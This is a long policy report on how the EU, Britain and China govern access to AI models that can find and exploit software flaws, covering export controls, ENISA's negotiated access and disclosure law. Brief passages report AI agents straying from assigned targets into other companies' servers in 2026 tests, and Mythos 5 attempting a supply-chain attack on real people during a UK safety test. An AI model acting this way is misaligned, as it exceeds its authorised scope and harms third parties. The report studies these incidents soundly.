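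The Commission can amend Annex I, but only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in Wassenaar and similar groups, or under international treaties. In January 2024 it proposed adding items that those groups had failed to control because of delays. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) describes the latest changes as reflecting "decisions and commitments" within the groups. The word "commitments" may mean that the Commission can list an item once EU governments have committed to controlling it, even if Russia prevents a formal decision.

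EU governments could try to apply export controls to AI models, but there is no sign of a public proposal to do so. MLex's *EU’s dual-use goods export-control list updated to include new technologies* names AI processors among the additions to a revised EU list. These are chips, so adding them does not by itself control the models that run on them.

### Uneven enforcement and the current review

EU countries apply the same export control regulation differently. Bromley and Brockmann report that countries differ in how they interpret the control list, how much evidence they need to refuse a licence, and how willing they are to refuse one. The best available evidence is about surveillance technology, the existing trade most similar to trade in AI models that can hack.

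In 2024, member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, approved 293 and refused 13, according to the Commission. Companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, so the low refusal rate does not prove that officials are careless. Reported breaches of all dual-use rules rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024, which could mean more illegal exports or better detection.

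Human Rights Watch sent freedom-of-information requests to all 27 member states and received incomplete answers. It still found exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda, and argues that such exports have probably contributed to abuses. The licensing data alone cannot show how the buyers used the technology. The exports may have been lawful, since the regulation requires authorities to consider human rights but does not ban sales to every government with a bad record.

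The Commission's annual reports list the types of item and the destinations separately, so a reader can't tell which country received spyware and which received something less dangerous. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that more detail could reveal who they are. That is a fair concern for a country with one exporter, but it does not justify withholding the link between items and destinations for the EU as a whole. Authorities in Bulgaria, Poland and Sweden also replied in writing, and Human Rights Watch published their answers in full. If member states licensed AI models under the same reporting rules, outsiders would find it very hard to check which countries were getting them.

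The European Commission is reviewing the whole regulation. It announced the review in June (European Commission, 2026), and responses to the public consultation are due by 15 October (Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*). *EU dual-use goods exporters asked for input on review of export control* (Yang, 2026) reports that the review will examine the controls on surveillance technology and that the Commission wants better and faster data from member states. The last revision began in 2011, and Parliament and the Council did not adopt it until 2021, so a member state that wants to control exports of cyber-capable models soon would do better to use its own control list.

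## How ENISA and national agencies in Europe obtained access

European agencies had to negotiate access to cyber-capable models because no EU law could make a company provide it. ENISA got access to OpenAI's models in July 2026 and to one of Anthropic's Mythos models by September, five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. France, Germany and Poland have separate arrangements with OpenAI. Most other member states have no publicly known arrangement.

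### From the April launch to Anthropic's offer

The UK's AI Security Institute was the only organisation outside the United States in the first group with access to Mythos Preview, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). EU officials had to assess the model without access to it. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, published in April, called the model a "generational jump" in developing exploits without human help. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, had particular reason to worry because flaws in internet-facing software had been the most damaging way into those institutions for two years running.

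Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access to Mythos, according to TNW's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. They had learned that the model was finding flaws in software that European banks and governments use every day, while no European institution could see the findings. The central bank also called euro-area banks together to discuss the risk.

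OpenAI made the EU an offer in May. By then, Anthropic had held several meetings with the European Commission. Commission officials flew to San Francisco in the last week of May, and that weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) dates the start of the negotiations to late May, but the other accounts describe weeks of talks before then, so this is probably the date of Anthropic's offer.

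TNW thinks the political pressure changed Anthropic's position. The pressure probably helped, but Anthropic may have wanted to include ENISA anyway, since it announced the wider June expansion of Glasswing within days.

### Whether ENISA had Mythos in June

Some reports gave the impression that ENISA already had the model. Techzine titled its article *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, and the Financial Times listed ENISA among the organisations in the June expansion.

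ENISA almost certainly had no working access then. TNW quoted its spokesperson as saying, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed." On 1 June the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed only the possibility of future access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says the offer was followed by months of wrangling over the type and scope of access.

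The US order of 12 June made the talks harder, but it does not explain most of the delay. It was in force for 18 days, while ENISA waited about 100 days between Anthropic's offer and the confirmation of its access. The order also named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, not Mythos Preview, the only Mythos model at the time of the offer. Anthropic could arguably have supplied ENISA with the older model throughout June, but it had good reason not to try after receiving a letter that threatened prosecution.

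Techzine reports that Mythos 5 was at first restored only for approved US organisations, so the order's indirect effect may have been larger. It is not publicly known how much of the remaining delay was due to the US government and how much to the unsettled terms.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and no one has publicly confirmed that ENISA has either newer version. Anthropic's October rules include Mythos models in all three tiers of its programme, so ENISA could apply for a newer one if its existing agreement does not already provide it.

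### The terms they had to settle

Neither side has published the agreement. TNW's list of likely sticking points is a sensible guess, because any agency that wants to use a restricted-access model on government systems has to settle much the same questions.

ENISA works with the cybersecurity agencies of all 27 member states, many of which would like to use the Mythos model. Anthropic does not let customers share their access. ENISA could, for example, tell the Portuguese agency about a flaw found with Mythos, but it could not give the agency a login unless Anthropic agreed.

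ENISA can examine published source code fairly freely. Testing a hospital's live network requires the hospital's permission and could disrupt its work, so a supplier might want to approve such tests one at a time or exclude them.

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default. These records could include unfixed flaws in EU institutions' systems, and the company has to obey American court orders. Info.sk claims that a key open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. No stronger source supports this, and it may be a garbled account of the data-retention problem.

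In May Anthropic announced that Glasswing partners could share findings with outside security teams, regulators and open-source maintainers, Techzine reported. General permission to share should therefore have been easy to agree. Sharing an unfixed flaw with 27 governments is harder to agree, because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely and some governments also have agencies that break into computers. Information sharing is already weak in Europe. ENISA gave important organisations in the EU 26.3 points out of 100 for exchanging information with their peers, according to Help Net Security.

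Glasswing participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. At those prices, reading 100 million tokens of code would cost $2,500 before any discount. It is not known whether ENISA pays these prices.

### What ENISA can do for member states

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. ENISA gives advice, runs exercises and helps national agencies cooperate, but it cannot give them orders. According to HeadTopics' *Enisa 2026*, it does not intervene directly in incidents or conduct its own investigations. Each government decides whether to blame an attack on anyone.

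Governments do not always agree on those decisions. After attacks on refrigeration systems, France blamed Iran, while Italy's foreign minister suggested that pro-Russian activists might be responsible. ENISA does not comment on the situation in individual member states.

Access to AI models is divided in the same way. ENISA's agreement with Anthropic gives the Spanish agency no right to use Mythos, and ENISA cannot order a Spanish power company to fix a flaw that Mythos finds. France can negotiate its own agreement and keep the results secret. The Commission can coordinate these efforts but cannot decide which national agency a company should supply.

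ENISA's first published results concern software that EU institutions use, probably because the EU has more direct control over its own institutions, which CERT-EU helps to protect.

ENISA's size is another limit. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the agency is not a large organisation and that testing two such models properly is a substantial job. The AI Office is separately responsible for checking whether the models comply with the AI Act.

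### National agencies and NATO

OpenAI names several European recipients of its cyber models. Anthropic has published no such list, so the table probably understates access to Mythos.

| Recipient | Known access | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ENISA | Mythos 5; OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra | Testing the models; finding flaws in software used by EU institutions |
| France (ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency) | OpenAI models | No details from OpenAI |
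| Germany (national cyber agency) | OpenAI models | No details from OpenAI |
| Poland (national cyber agency) | OpenAI models | Finding flaws in MikroTik routers |
| NATO's core institutions | OpenAI models | Protecting NATO networks |
| Ukraine's digital ministry | OpenAI's Daybreak | Finding and fixing flaws in civilian infrastructure |

The Financial Times list for Mythos covered organisations in seven EU countries, including France and Germany. Those organisations may be companies rather than government agencies. Poland was not on that list but also has reported access, which brings the total to eight member states. The other 19, including Greece, where ENISA has its headquarters, have no reported access. Some of them may have unannounced arrangements, since OpenAI presents its list as examples. They can also apply through OpenAI's route for governments, but OpenAI does not have to accept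 them.

NATO's arrangement with OpenAI became public in November. It runs through the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which operates the alliance's networks. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, 3,000 times the limit that the UK's AI Security Institute set for one attempt at its 32-step range. This figure doesn't measure how many flaws NATO found, and because it counts "raw" tokens, it may include the same code many times if the model reread it at each step. As OpenAI describes it, the arrangement covers NATO's core institutions, so it does not give the Estonian or Greek government a model of its own.

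OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, an exercise that trains people to play the attacker and is run by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Participants built AI agents for cyber operations and worked alongside them, and Daybreak was part of the technical set-up. OpenAI's terms forbid governments to use the programme for offensive operations. An exercise on a simulated network does not obviously break that rule, but participants can use what they learn in a real attack.

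### What the access has produced

ENISA used an OpenAI model to find four flaws, all of which now have fixes. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* describes the worst one, which has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. It was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software flaws. The program did not check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link, so an attacker who got hold of an old link could reset the password and take over the account.

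In November ENISA and CERT-EU published a joint report on a larger review, covering 27 software projects. By OpenAI's account, the reviewers used several advanced models, including OpenAI's through Daybreak, and tools such as a security plug-in for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as genuine.

This is a very low rate of false alarms, and the maintainers were well placed to judge. With 88 cases, chance could move the figure by only a few percentage points, but how the reviewers selected those cases matters more. OpenAI does not say how many issues the models raised, or how many staff discarded before contacting a maintainer. If experts checked every issue first, the 95% reflects their judgement as much as the models' accuracy.

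The figure also leaves out any flaws that the models missed. A genuine issue can be trivial, and OpenAI gives no breakdown by severity. It also doesn't mention a comparison with ordinary scanning software, which would have shown how much the advanced models added. The result is good evidence that maintainers didn't waste time on false reports, a common complaint about AI-generated reports, but it is weak evidence for choosing one supplier over another because it combines the results of several models.

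The Polish case is smaller but easier to interpret. CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik's routers. Its researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. MikroTik is a Latvian company, and Latvia is one of the 19 member states with no reported access, so one country's access can help others.

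Clubic also reports that ENISA and CERT-EU have used advanced models since July to monitor EU institutions continuously. ENISA has published no separate results for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 may have been among the other models in the November review, but OpenAI does not name them.

### The Commission's July plan

The European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July 2026, a week after the US order ended. In it, the Commission complains that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use the most advanced models.

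The Commission's main measure on access is a "European Blueprint", due by the end of 2026, with guidance for AI companies on which European organisations should get access, how to identify them and what security they need. It should cover EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security firms and researchers. The Commission also wants companies to give early notice of new trusted-access programmes, and it may explore joint purchasing with member states.

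The Blueprint will not impose new obligations on companies, so Anthropic could ignore it. It might still help a company that wants more European customers but cannot easily vet them. A Greek grid operator that meets published European criteria would be a safer applicant than one the company has never heard of, although the US government could still block the sale.

The Commission also wants the Blueprint to set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. A guidance document cannot restore access, so the most useful preparation would be to have a replacement model that agencies have already tested on the same work.

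ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are building a secure platform where public authorities and infrastructure operators can test AI models on simulated networks. It is due by the end of 2026. Participants must bring their own access keys and pay their own costs. The platform will therefore help organisations assess models they can already access, but it will not give them restricted-access models without a supplier's approval.

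The Commission plans to create a separate European capacity in 2027 for evaluating models before release. Most leading organisations that evaluate models for developers are outside the EU, and a credible European evaluator would give Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to share models earlier.

The plan also includes measures to repair software. The Commission wants to match important open-source projects with sponsors who can lend staff or AI tools, and to hold a competition to develop AI that helps fix flaws. This work may help countries without access more than the Blueprint does, because everyone who installs a repaired program benefits. According to HeadTopics, ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, thinks defenders are losing in the short term, and he called the number of known flaws, over 40,000, unsustainable even before the newest models arrived.

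### American suppliers or European models

The case for relying on American suppliers is that their models are available now, have already helped European agencies find serious flaws, and would be extremely expensive to match. The Commission estimates that Europe's own frontier models would need hundreds of billions of euros, most of it from private investors. By comparison, the EU is spending about €200 million under its current budget on a narrower purpose, AI tools for cybersecurity and the security of AI itself.

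The Commission, however, warns that Europe could remain dependent on systems "that others can suddenly switch off". The events of June make this warning hard to dismiss. Using both Anthropic and OpenAI protects ENISA if one company refuses to supply it, and OpenAI's models were available during the long Mythos talks. Having two suppliers offers much less protection against the US government, which could restrict both companies on the same day.

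France certifies cloud services that meet strict conditions, which reduces the risk that a foreign supplier will shut them down. But Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, acknowledged in a June interview quoted by Clubic that certification cannot guarantee access to a technology if a government blocks its export. He favours developing national or European alternatives without trying to become completely self-sufficient.

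The French bank BNP Paribas and the AI developer Mistral started work on an alternative to Mythos during the spring standoff, according to TNW. The Commission has also awarded public computing time to a consortium called EUROPA, which will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. That could give Europe valuable experience in training large models, but training a model in many languages does not by itself make it good at finding software flaws.

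European agencies can also download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, which the Commission encourages. In July ENISA (2026) expected such models to roughly match the leading closed models within 9 to 12 months. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a shorter gap of four to seven months. Either delay might be acceptable for routine checks of old software, and a foreign government could not switch off a copy that an agency held. But attackers can download the same model on the same day, so an agency that relied only on open-weight models would lose the head start that made early access to Mythos worth negotiating for.

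## Rules on using the models and reporting the flaws they find

An organisation that uses a cyber-capable model to find a flaw in somebody else's software usually has no duty under EU law to tell anyone. The software's manufacturer has the main reporting duty, which applies only once an attacker has exploited the flaw. Until then, the finder and the manufacturer mostly decide whether a hospital in another country hears about it. EU law is stricter about how organisations may look for flaws.

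### Testing with and without permission

Anyone with access to a model still needs permission to test other people's computers. Directive 2013/40/EU, on attacks against information systems, requires member states to criminalize intentionally entering a computer system "without right", at least when the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. A security firm with a contract to test a hospital's network has that right as long as it stays within the contract. The directive also covers making attack tools, but only if the maker intends them for use in a crime, so a bank may generate an exploit to test its own systems.

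A company that examines its own copy of a product in a laboratory does not normally break these rules, although the product's licence may forbid taking the software apart. The legal risk comes when the company tests an exploit on a stranger's live system.

Poland's criminal code punishes unauthorised access with up to two years in prison. Article 269c, added in 2017, exempts people who acted only to secure the system or to develop a way of securing it. The exemption applies only if they immediately told whoever runs the system about the danger, caused no damage, and harmed no public or private interest. A researcher who breaks into a Polish hospital's server with good intentions therefore has a strong legal reason to tell the hospital at once, while one who finds the same flaw in a laboratory does not.

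Legal protection for security researchers varies between EU member states. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) encourages but does not require governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers. A company that tests live systems in several countries therefore has to check the law in each one.

AI agents make intent harder to determine. An agent may leave its assigned target and break into another company's server, as agents did in several tests in 2026, even if the person who started it did not intend this. Under the directive, a company can be liable if poor supervision allowed a person under its authority to commit the crime for its benefit, but a model is not a person. A prosecutor could argue that someone who knew the risk and ran the agent anyway had accepted the result, which some countries treat as a form of intent.

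### Extra rules for banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Its definition of ICT services covers digital services supplied on an ongoing basis, which would normally include a subscription to a cyber-capable model. A firm that subscribes must vet the supplier and record the contract in a register, and it remains fully responsible for its own compliance. The contract must state where the supplier processes data and how either side can end it.

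DORA requires more if the service supports a "critical or important function", such as payments. The bank and its supervisors must then have the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank needs a plan for replacing the service. Occasional code scans probably do not support such a function, but continuous monitoring of a payment system might. The standard terms of Anthropic and OpenAI, which give the companies wide discretion to cut off customers, fit badly with these requirements. A bank would have to negotiate better terms or avoid using the model for critical or important functions.

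EU financial supervisors also directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud therefore buys it from a supervised company, but the supervisors do not control Anthropic's decisions about who may use the model.

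Banks must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some banks, mainly large ones, that must have testers imitate real attackers on their live systems, normally at least every three years. These testers need proven expertise, a good reputation and, if they come from outside the bank, insurance. A qualified tester may use an AI model, but one without access to the best models might imitate a weaker attacker than the bank will face.

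Under DORA, a bank must report major incidents to its supervisor but may choose whether to report a serious cyber threat. DORA therefore does not require a bank to report an unexploited flaw that it finds in a supplier's software.

### What manufacturers must report

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026, and its main requirements start on 11 December 2027. Jones Day (2026) notes that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product.

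Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting the product's security. A vulnerability counts as "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An example of a severe incident is an attacker planting malicious code in the manufacturer's software updates. The preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith testing, so manufacturers do not have to report most of what defenders find with AI models.

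| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | One month after the fuller notification |

The first two deadlines run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Under the European Commission's guidance, described in Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, a manufacturer is aware once it is reasonably certain of the event after a prompt initial assessment. The final report on an exploited flaw has no fixed due date until a measure to protect users is available, so a manufacturer that never produces such a measure may never have to file the report.

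The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. The act sets no deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer takes too long, the national response team that received its report may warn users instead.

### How a warning reaches other countries

A manufacturer sends its report through a platform run by ENISA. The report goes to the response team of the country where the manufacturer makes most of its cybersecurity decisions, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The response team must forward it without delay to its counterparts in other member states where the product is available.

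The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when the first team may wait. The danger of spreading the information must outweigh the benefit, even with limits on how the other teams handle it. One of these conditions must also apply:

- The manufacturer expects to provide a fix or other protection within 72 hours. If it misses that deadline, the team must forward the report.
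- The report contains enough information for someone to build an exploit. The team may wait until protection is available.
- The team can share enough for the others to protect their countries. The full report follows once protection is available.
- The team is mediating between the finder and the manufacturer. It may wait as long as strictly necessary and until those involved agree to disclosure.

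Only the first condition has a fixed time limit. The Commission expected the second to apply in "rare cases", where even an attacker with little skill could use the report. Cyber-capable models could make those cases much more common, because they help unskilled people turn a short description of a flaw into a working attack.

The first team may also withhold a report from a particular country if its response team has been hacked or cannot keep information secret. This is reasonable, since a leak would endanger every user of the product. But organisations in the countries with the weakest response teams may be the last to learn about the flaw.

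### Coordinated disclosure under NIS2

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling a manufacturer about a flaw privately so it can be fixed before anyone publishes it. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for important organisations, requires every member state to name a response team that can mediate. The team helps whoever found the flaw contact the manufacturer, can negotiate a timetable and must accept anonymous reports. If the flaw could seriously affect organisations in several member states, the national teams are supposed to cooperate where appropriate.

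NIS2 does not require the finder to use this service. The Cyber Resilience Act likewise lets anyone report a flaw to a national team or ENISA voluntarily, and reporting does not by itself increase the finder's liability. But the new platform does not yet accept voluntary reports, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Finders have to contact a team or ENISA some other way.

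NIS2 also requires hospitals, power companies and other important organisations to manage risks from their suppliers and report significant incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. These duties do not help a hospital deal with a flaw it has not heard about.

A proposed law, also called the Digital Omnibus but separate from the one that amended the AI Act, would create a single place to report incidents under NIS2, DORA and several other laws. Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act* describes no new duty to report unexploited flaws. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026 and had yet to negotiate with Parliament.

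### A German product in a Polish hospital

Suppose an American company uses a restricted-access model to examine its own copy of German file server software and finds a serious flaw. A Polish hospital uses the same software to store patient records. There is no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw.

| Organisation | Duty before exploitation | Duty after exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American finder | None under these EU laws | None, unless it is itself affected or covered by another rule |
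| German manufacturer | No duty to notify authorities or users under the reporting rules | Report within 24 and 72 hours of becoming aware; tell affected users |
| German response team | Help with disclosure if asked | Forward the manufacturer's report to Poland, unless it has grounds to wait |
| Polish hospital | Manage its general cyber risks | Report a significant incident if it is attacked |

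EU law sets no deadline for telling the hospital about the flaw before an attack. If the American company keeps the flaw to itself, the hospital may never hear about it. If the company tells the manufacturer, the hospital will probably learn of the flaw when a security update appears, but only if somebody there reads the announcement.

The reporting rules do not guarantee a quick warning after an attack either. If the first victim is a law firm in Spain that does not know how the attacker got in, the manufacturer may not learn of the attack, and its 24-hour reporting period will not start until it does. Its report could then reach the Polish response team within about a day, or much later if the German team decides to delay passing it on. The manufacturer must still tell affected users in the meantime.

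From December 2027, manufacturers will have to handle flaws effectively throughout a product's support period, which will normally be at least five years. This should get more flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. But the duty will generally cover a server sold before that date only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it later, and hospitals often keep equipment for many years.

From December 2027, if the American company builds the German software into a product that it sells in the EU, it would also have to report the flaw to the German manufacturer and deal with it in that product. It still would not have to tell the hospital, unless the hospital used that product and a separate duty to inform users applied.

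If the German product were a scanner or an infusion pump regulated as a medical device, the Cyber Resilience Act would not apply. EU medical-device law has its own reporting rules, but they focus on harm to health and on safety corrections to devices. An unexploited flaw that nobody has started to fix would not normally trigger them.

### Disclosure terms in company programmes

AI companies set deadlines for some of the flaws the law doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of publishing details 30 days after reporting a serious flaw and 45 days after reporting a lesser one, or when a fix comes out if that is sooner. These targets apply to reports made from 1 January 2027. Earlier reports have a 90-day deadline.

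Anthropic may grant a manufacturer that is making progress another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of seven. Anthropic normally waits 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so its earlier announcement presumably contains less. VulnCheck, a security company, complained that an older version of the policy was inconsistent about timing. It also found that Anthropic had left ten flaws unpublished past the 90-day deadline.

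The policy would not help the Polish hospital in this example, because it covers only flaws that Anthropic itself finds, not those found by customers such as the American company. Tech Brew reports that some early Mythos partners had asked for confidentiality agreements. Anthropic later relaxed these, but a customer that is allowed to share a finding can still choose not to.

OpenAI's disclosure policy of June 2025 set no default deadline for the flaws it finds in other companies' software. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, gives manufacturers 90 days to fix a flaw and normally gives users another 30 to install the fix. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it names the manufacturer and product within a week of reporting a flaw but keeps the technical details secret.

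### Whether to wait for a fix

The main argument for delaying publication is that flaws take much longer to fix than to find. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of fixes for only 629, or about 12%. Some reports were only days old and others may have been false alarms, so the share fixed will probably rise. But if Anthropic had published every flaw immediately, attackers would have had thousands of flaws to exploit before fixes were available, and users need time to install a fix even after it is published.

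A public deadline can understate the wait, because Anthropic's 30 days start when it reports a flaw, not when a model finds it. By the same figures, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as genuine, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed. The software's maintainers already knew about some of the rest, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

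Organisations in countries without access carry much of the risk during this wait. An American bank with Mythos can scan its own systems, find the flaw and disconnect the affected server the same day. The Polish hospital has the same server but cannot protect itself against a flaw it does not know about. Secrecy protects the hospital only until attackers find the flaw, and they can search for it with an open-weight model. The position is worse outside the EU, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not require anyone to forward reports to response teams in countries such as Kenya or Ukraine.

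Shorter disclosure deadlines help only if somebody can fix the flaw in time. Otherwise, a hospital that uses the software learns about the flaw on the same day as criminals do. Naming only the product, as Google does, is safer, but an attacker with a capable model still learns where to look.

There is therefore a strong case for delaying technical details but a much weaker one for delaying protective advice, because a finder can often tell national response teams to block a port or switch off a feature without explaining the flaw. A national team can also work directly with a foreign manufacturer, as OpenAI says CERT Polska did with MikroTik. If a finder is unwilling to contact dozens of countries itself, a team like this could pass on the advice, but the finder has to tell the team first.

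## Rules in the United Kingdom, China and other countries

Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, months before any EU body had a Mythos model. The institute had access because Anthropic agreed to it, and in September Anthropic reportedly did not include it in testing Mythos 5.1. China's government proposed export controls on AI hacking technology in October, but the draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models over the internet. South Korea, India and Singapore rely heavily on American or Chinese suppliers.

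### Britain's access to Mythos

The institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had access to Mythos Preview early enough to publish results in April, including the model's 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, counts Britain among "a few countries" that could run evaluations at first. The institute may therefore not have been the only foreign tester, but most American allies had no access.

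The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains that the institute receives models through voluntary agreements with the developers. No British statute lets it demand a model or delay a release, whereas the European Commission can threaten a fine if a developer refuses an evaluation. The voluntary system has still worked well for Britain, because developers have given the institute versions without safeguards, which a regulator might have difficulty obtaining. But a developer can stop providing models at any time.

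Anthropic seems to have done that with Mythos 5.1, which it released to approved partners on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the institute but gave access to similar American organisations. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard supports this, though it relies on one unnamed person. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations.

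Anthropic has not explained the decision. British officials reportedly fear a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, but the evidence for that is thin, since OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same weeks, and the institute later published results for GPT-6.2 Astra too. An incident in July may have made Anthropic hesitate to send the institute its next model, though no report connects the two events. Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people during one of the institute's own tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident. Pressure from Washington is also possible but equally unproven.

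The institute's access for testing also does little to help a British hospital that wants to scan its own network. The institute can warn the hospital about what attackers may soon be able to do, but the hospital still has to apply to the developer for access.

### British export law

Britain's export rules matter mainly for companies that develop models there, such as Google DeepMind in London. The Export Control Act 2002 lets the government control technology transfers, however they are made, and the Export Control Order 2008 contains much of the detail. Great Britain kept the EU's 2009 regulation on dual-use items when the UK left the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU's 2021 regulation.

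The 2009 regulation, like its EU successor, treats sending software or technology abroad electronically, or making it available to people there, as an export. Describing controlled technology over the telephone can also be an export. The British control list has the same intrusion-software entries and public-domain exemption as the EU's. British law also leaves the same doubt about remote access.

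British law is stricter than EU law on military users. Since 2022 the government has been able to require a licence for unlisted items meant for the armed forces, police or security services of a country under an arms embargo, and it applies this rule to China. The government must inform the exporter first. A British official who wanted to stop the sale of a general-purpose model to a Chinese military hacking unit would not need to make the argument the EU rule requires, that the model is a kind of production equipment.

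### The Chinese rules already in force

China controls technology exports through two separate systems. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and dual-use items. It applies when an item leaves China and when a Chinese citizen or organisation supplies it to a foreign person or organisation. The second case resembles the American deemed-export rule. The Commerce Ministry (商务部) publishes a licensing catalogue under this law each year, most recently *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025). The law also has a catch-all for unlisted goods, technology and services that may endanger national security. Because the catch-all includes services, Beijing could in principle use it to stop a foreign customer from querying a model.

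The other system is based on the Foreign Trade Law, under which the ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. China added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The same revision restricted techniques for finding software vulnerabilities and writing malicious code, so some hacking tools probably needed a licence long before the current draft. Since July 2026, the catalogue has also covered technology that companies transfer as part of investments abroad, according to Zhong Lun's *China's Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*.

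China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Some providers must pass a security assessment, and inspectors can ask about training data and algorithms. The rules give Beijing power over foreign models entering China, but they do not cover Chinese companies that serve only users abroad or limit what those users may do with Chinese models.

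A 2021 Chinese regulation on software vulnerabilities is a less obvious obstacle. It forbids people who find unpublished flaws from sharing them with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. If a model hosted in Hangzhou found an unknown flaw in German software and described it to a bank in Brazil, the Chinese company might have broken the rule. The company could reasonably argue that the bank found the flaw, using the model as a tool. The drafters had human researchers in mind, and the text doesn't make clear whether that argument would succeed.

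### China's October draft

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reports that the banned technologies include AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and that those needing a licence include AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The American, EU and British control lists have no entries this specific to AI hacking.

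It is unclear how these entries would apply to a general-purpose model that can write exploits. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that officials may ask whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for certain sensitive uses, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ban would then not cover an ordinary chatbot, but might cover a product built to produce malware. The phrase "specially designed" causes much the same difficulty in American and European law.

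General models could still need a licence because of their size or quality. The draft covers weights, important checkpoints (saved copies from training), source code and training methods for any model that meets one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, safety or volume of use.

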